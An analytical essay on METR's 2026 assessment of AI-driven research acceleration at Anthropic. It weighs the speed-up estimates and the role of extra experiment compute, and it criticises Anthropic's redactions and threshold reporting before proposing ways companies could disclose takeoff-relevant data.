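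This assumption matters a lot because the strongest models score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks. If success follows the usual S-shaped curve, going from 98% to 99% on an easy test takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 67% on a hard one. A few badly written questions can therefore move the top scores a lot. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the index, lists a shortage of sufficiently hard benchmarks and sensitivity to the choice of benchmarks as limitations of Anthropic's version.

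METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were understated, 1.9 would be too high. For example, if the index really rose 13.5 points a year in the earlier period but appeared to rise only 10, a later rise of 19 points a year would look like a 1.9-fold speed-up when the true figure was 1.4. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like acceleration.

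The public benchmark evidence supports an acceleration more strongly than a doubling. METR's confidence in the higher figure depends partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures forecasters used the same figure when they updated their model in November.

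The 80% figure applies to October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. This fits Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which attributed the upward bend in Anthropic's index to human research. The index also lags behind AI's contribution to research, because a model's score reflects the research that went into building it, not what the model later contributes to its successor.

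METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. The interviews gave a less consistent picture of what did:

- One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas.
- Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.
- Anthropic's staff as a whole had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

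The 12-fold uplift that staff informally report comes from Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions. METR treated these as very loose evidence. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's main reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it could soon. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

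That finding is less informative about σ than it may seem, because if Anthropic adds chips as fast as AI adds research labour, the ratio between the two barely changes and even a very low σ wouldn't slow progress. The bottleneck would appear only if labour kept growing and compute didn't. METR's details might show which situation Anthropic is in, but the analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

### What Anthropic redacted

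Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

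The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which are almost exactly what takeoff modellers need. Estimates of algorithmic progress would help determine r, and details of bottlenecks would help determine σ.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. That concern is reasonable for a training method, which a rival could copy, but less convincing for a growth rate, which shows how fast a company is improving but not the methods it uses.

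METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain, so publishing all of it might not have settled the disagreement.

Bot Mutiny reports other details that affect how much to trust the result. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. None of this suggests that the conclusion is wrong, but the risk of losing access gives METR some reason to soften its criticism.

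### Did more experiment compute do part of the work?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company also uses compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI gives a company a strong reason to buy more compute. If ideas become easy to code, researchers have more of them to test, and each extra chip becomes more valuable.

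The argument uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45:

1. AI multiplies research labour by K.
2. Suppose compute always costs the same, and each additional unit of research speed is worth the same to the company. The company then buys experiment compute until this has also grown K-fold.
3. Software progress becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. Measured in logarithms, labour contributes 55% of the increase and compute 45%.

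According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, AI's direct effect accounts for 44% of the acceleration, extra compute for 36%, and other causes for 20%. The first two make up the 80% that METR attributed to AI, split 55% to 45%.

Tadepalli offers a charitable reading of the 80%, which is that the compute might never have been worth buying without AI, so METR could reasonably have counted its effect as AI's. The combined effect of AI and compute is probably more useful for forecasting the next two years, because companies will keep buying chips. But in a software intelligence explosion the chips are fixed, so only AI's direct effect counts.

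Suppose AI's whole contribution makes overall progress 1.8 times as fast, which is 80% of the way to doubling its speed. Software must then advance 2.2 times as fast. If experiment compute stayed on its old trend, this would take a researcher uplift of 4.2. If compute grew in proportion to uplift, an uplift of 2.2 would be enough. Without the extra chips, the same 2.2 uplift would make overall progress only 1.36 times as fast. Tadepalli's argument therefore roughly halves the uplift that METR's result implies. It also makes limits on research compute look like a more effective way to slow AI development.

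#### Does compute cost the same however much a company buys?

Tadepalli assumes this in the calculation but concedes that it is probably false. Extra experiment compute has to come from buying chips or diverting them from training and customers, and both get more expensive as the company needs more compute.

If the cost of an additional chip rises in proportion to C^e, where C is the amount of experiment compute, the company stops buying sooner. AI's direct share of the combined effect becomes

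(0.55 + e) / (1 + e)

At constant cost, e is 0 and the share is 55%. The share reaches 80% when e is 1.25, meaning the cost rises about 2.4-fold with each doubling of compute. Barlark gives Tadepalli's threshold as about 2.5-fold. But this formula treats AI and compute as the only causes of the acceleration. If other factors explain a fifth of it, as METR thinks, AI's direct share of the total is only 64% when e is 1.25.

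One can roughly estimate e from Anthropic's accounts. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The ratio of revenue to this expense fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third. Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost more than its usual supply.

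At the earlier ratio, the same revenue would have required about $8.16 billion of compute, so Anthropic paid roughly $1.7 billion extra. If the short-term compute accounts for all of the extra spending, it cost about 1.5 times the usual price. The short-term compute raised Anthropic's supply by about two-thirds. Paying 1.5 times the usual price for a two-thirds increase corresponds to a 1.75-fold rise in cost for each doubling of supply, or an e of about 0.8. AI's direct share would then be 75% of the combined effect and 60% of the whole acceleration.

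This estimate is crude because revenue depends on much more than compute, and experiments use only some of the chips. Doubling experiment compute therefore less than doubles total demand, and its cost may rise more slowly than this calculation assumes. Even so, the accounts suggest that constant cost is a poor assumption for 2026.

If labour and compute are complements, extra compute matters more. According to Barlark, AI's direct share then stays below 75% even if the cost rises fourfold with every doubling. The quotes from Anthropic's staff support the possibility that labour and compute are complements. One researcher described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code.

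#### Did experiment compute grow faster than before?

Anthropic's experiment compute could have contributed to the acceleration only if it grew faster than before. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that the company's total compute spending has grown fourfold a year over the long run. Sacra's figures are $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $4.4 billion for the same months of 2025, a 4.3-fold increase, so total spending grew only slightly faster than its long-run trend.

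Research could have received a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimated that research and training took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. Even if they had taken all of it in 2026, leaving none for customers, spending on them would have been only about 1.8 times the old trend, below the 2.2 times that Tadepalli's full adjustment requires.

The table shows AI's direct share for different amounts of extra experiment compute. It assumes a 2.2-fold speed-up of software from AI and compute together, and that other causes explain a fifth of the acceleration:

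| Experiment compute relative to its old trend | AI's direct share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|
| 1 (no extra growth) | 80% |
| 1.07 (same share of total spending as in 2025) | 77% |
| 1.25 | 70% |
| 1.5 | 61% |
| 1.8 (research and training take everything) | 54% |
| 2.2 (compute grows as much as uplift) | 44% |

On these figures, Tadepalli's mechanism is probably real, but 44% looks too low. The true share could still be well below 80%, because Anthropic may have moved chips from final training runs to experiments, or got more compute per dollar than in earlier years. The share would also be lower if compute had more weight than in Greenblatt's formula, as company budgets suggest it does. If labour's exponent were a third and compute had adjusted fully, AI's direct share would be about 27%.

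Another possible reply to Tadepalli is that Anthropic couldn't reallocate compute quickly enough. For AI to get 80% of the combined effect at constant cost, the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment. Tadepalli would be shocked if frontier companies were that slow. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview, reports that the chief financial officer spends 30% to 40% of the working week on compute strategy. But the interview also stresses the long lead times for new compute, so Anthropic may be able to reallocate its existing chips quickly even though it is slow to get more.

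Data on Anthropic's monthly experiment compute since early 2024 would come close to settling the dispute, because it would show which row of the table applies. The data would need to exclude compute used for final training runs, for serving customers and for running AI researchers. The price Anthropic paid for its last additional chips would test the assumption about costs, and a trial that assigned compute at random would provide the exponents.

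### A figure just below two

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Modellers can lose a lot of information when a company publishes a verdict like this instead of a number.

METR read the private version during its eleven weeks. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in it was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

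The public statement was accurate, but a forecaster could have read it as a speed-up of 1.3 just as easily as 1.97. In Greenblatt's formula, a speed-up of 1.3 requires a researcher uplift of about 2, and 1.97 requires about 5. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Anthropic used a factor of two because its safety policy has a threshold there. According to Cotra, the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation must plausibly be the cause.

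METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also accepted the February risk report's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. By November 10, Anthropic had stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

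The measurement is too noisy to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Reporting only whether the estimate is above or below the threshold discards nearly all its information, and gives a company an incentive to choose the analysis that produces the result it prefers. Anthropic could have published the central estimate with a range and still said that it didn't think it had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic deserves some credit for the rest of the report, though. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says much of the 186-page document is new and sometimes alarming information that the company didn't have to disclose.

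### What outsiders can compel

Almost everything known about AI research inside companies comes from voluntary disclosure. Laws give governments some power to demand more, but their purpose is to control dangerous models, and they don't cover most of the quantities used in takeoff models.

| Route | What it can compel | Main gap for takeoff models |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary publication | Nothing | The company chooses the measures and can stop |
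| Embedded evaluators | Only what the agreement promises | The company may control publication |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Only what the company's contract with them allows | They may check procedures and never measure research speed |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Documents, information and access to models, with fines for refusal | Little on experiments or staff; results may stay confidential |
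| California's transparency law | Safety frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports | No research inputs |
| Congressional subpoena | Existing documents and testimony | It can't create a measurement the company never made |

The fastest way to get company data is for companies to publish it voluntarily. Anthropic has published figures on automation, oversight and compute allocation, and OpenAI has published similar figures on agent use. However, companies still choose what to publish, and could stop if the figures become embarrassing.

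Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several organisations permanently. They would have access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and would monitor metrics like those it has published. This could improve on METR's visit, during which Anthropic could decline individual requests. Involving several organisations would also let two teams analyse the same records independently. Takeoff modellers would benefit only if the evaluators were also allowed to publish their findings.

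METR is the obvious candidate for such work because it has already piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If it measured the same quantities at all five, forecasters could for the first time compare companies with different ratios of compute to staff.

The September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. An auditor of internal controls might check that a company follows its own rules for securing models without asking how much compute it uses for experiments. The standards could require companies to keep consistent records of compute and AI use, which would cost little extra if auditors are already reviewing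 the company.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and restrict their sale. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers must document the compute they used to train a model, which would help estimate training efficiency. The required documents don't cover the many experiments that never became a product, or how much AI speeds up staff. The Act also exempts some research before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may have trouble reaching the internal models that matter most here.

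California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. The California summaries might mention research automation, but a company could comply with either law without disclosing its experiment compute, staff numbers or how much AI raises its researchers' productivity.

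Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A subpoena could probably produce METR's unredacted report within months, without relying on voluntary cooperation. But it would cover only one company at one point in time, and estimating σ and r requires comparable records over several years. It might also discourage other companies from letting evaluators in, if doing so could lead to disclosure later. A standing rule that applied to every large developer would avoid that problem.

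### Publishing figures without giving away secrets

Companies could give modellers much of what they need without revealing how they train their models. The best way to disguise a figure depends on how modellers will use it.

Delaying publication does little harm to estimates of σ or of the exponents on labour and compute, because these probably change slowly. Year-old records would be nearly as useful as current ones for a regression, and rivals could no longer react to the research budgets they revealed. Estimates of current uplift go out of date much faster. If uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumes for coding, a company that measures an uplift of 2 and publishes it six months later will already have reached 3.3. Companies should therefore release uplift estimates quickly but could delay releasing detailed compute records.

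Averaging several companies' figures hides each one, but it also removes the differences that make the data useful. Suppose one company doubles its experiment compute and its software progress speeds up by a third, while a second company's compute and pace stay the same. The comparison suggests an exponent on compute of about 0.4. The average shows only that compute and progress both rose, and anything else that changed in the industry that year could explain the faster progress. If the average covers only two companies, each can also use its own figure to work out the other's.

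A separate index for each company preserves the differences between them. Anthropic could largely settle Tadepalli's dispute by publishing an index of its experiment compute since early 2024, without disclosing chip counts. If that revealed too much, it could report only whether experiment compute was less than 1.25 times its old trend, between 1.25 and 1.75 times, or above 1.75 times. Under the assumptions in the table above, AI's direct share would be over 70% in the lowest band and under 55% in the highest. The company should fix the bands before it looks at the data, so that the estimate doesn't influence where the boundaries are set.

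Modellers could also ask an evaluator embedded in the company to run their calculations. The evaluator would run a regression on the unredacted records and publish only the estimates of r and σ, with their errors and a description of the sample. A second evaluator would repeat the calculation. The raw series would never leave the company, and a rival can't copy a training method from an elasticity. Anthropic might still object, since it redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, but it would have to explain how a single ratio helps a competitor.

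The company and the evaluator should agree on the list of calculations before the evaluator sees any data. The company could then refuse a calculation only in advance, when it doesn't know what the answer will be, and couldn't drop one halfway through as Anthropic did with the split between capabilities and safety. If it later withheld a result, the evaluator would publish the question and say that the company withheld the result.

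Redwood Research made a more modest request in its post on Mythos. It asked Anthropic to publish precise estimates of uplift, both the company's own and those of named senior staff, and to explain them even if some of the evidence had to be redacted. Such estimates take almost no effort to produce, and readers could compare them with later measurements to see whose judgement to trust.

Redacted evidence can also become public later. California's law lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they must publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the originals for five years. Agreements with evaluators could include the same rule and add a release date. Details of a training method worth protecting in 2026 may be common knowledge by 2028, and researchers could then check whether METR's 80% was a good guess.
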